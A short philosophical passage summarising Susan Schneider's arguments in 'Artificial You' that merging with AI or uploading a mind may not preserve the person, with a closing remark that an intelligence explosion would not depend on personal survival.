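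Susan Schneider predicts in her Global Brain Argument that people will become parts of a larger network. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that merging with AI might kill the person it was meant to enhance.

Many people who hope for a merger think of a person as a pattern of information, much like a program that can run on different computers. They believe the person survives as long as the pattern continues, whether on neurons or on chips. Schneider's objection begins with a case in which a machine scans your brain and creates an exact duplicate of your mind while you are still alive. The duplicate has your pattern, but it is somebody else, and you would not agree to die just because it would live on.

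Requiring the pattern to also continue without a break in one place would rule out the duplicate, but a gradual merger might still be unsafe because enhancement is supposed to change the pattern. Someone who adds a better memory today, faster reasoning next year and new emotions after that may end up with almost nothing in common with the original person. Schneider sees no clear way to say how much change a person can survive. She also points out that chips might not support consciousness, in which case replacing the wrong parts of a brain could leave a clever system with no experiences.

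These are good reasons for caution, but they concern whether a person would survive, and an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that. If an AI researcher replaced most of her brain and the result was a different person, or had no inner life, that would be terrible for her, but the result might still be excellent at designing AI, and the research would continue. She might also survive as the same person and still have nothing to contribute that the machines couldn't do without her.
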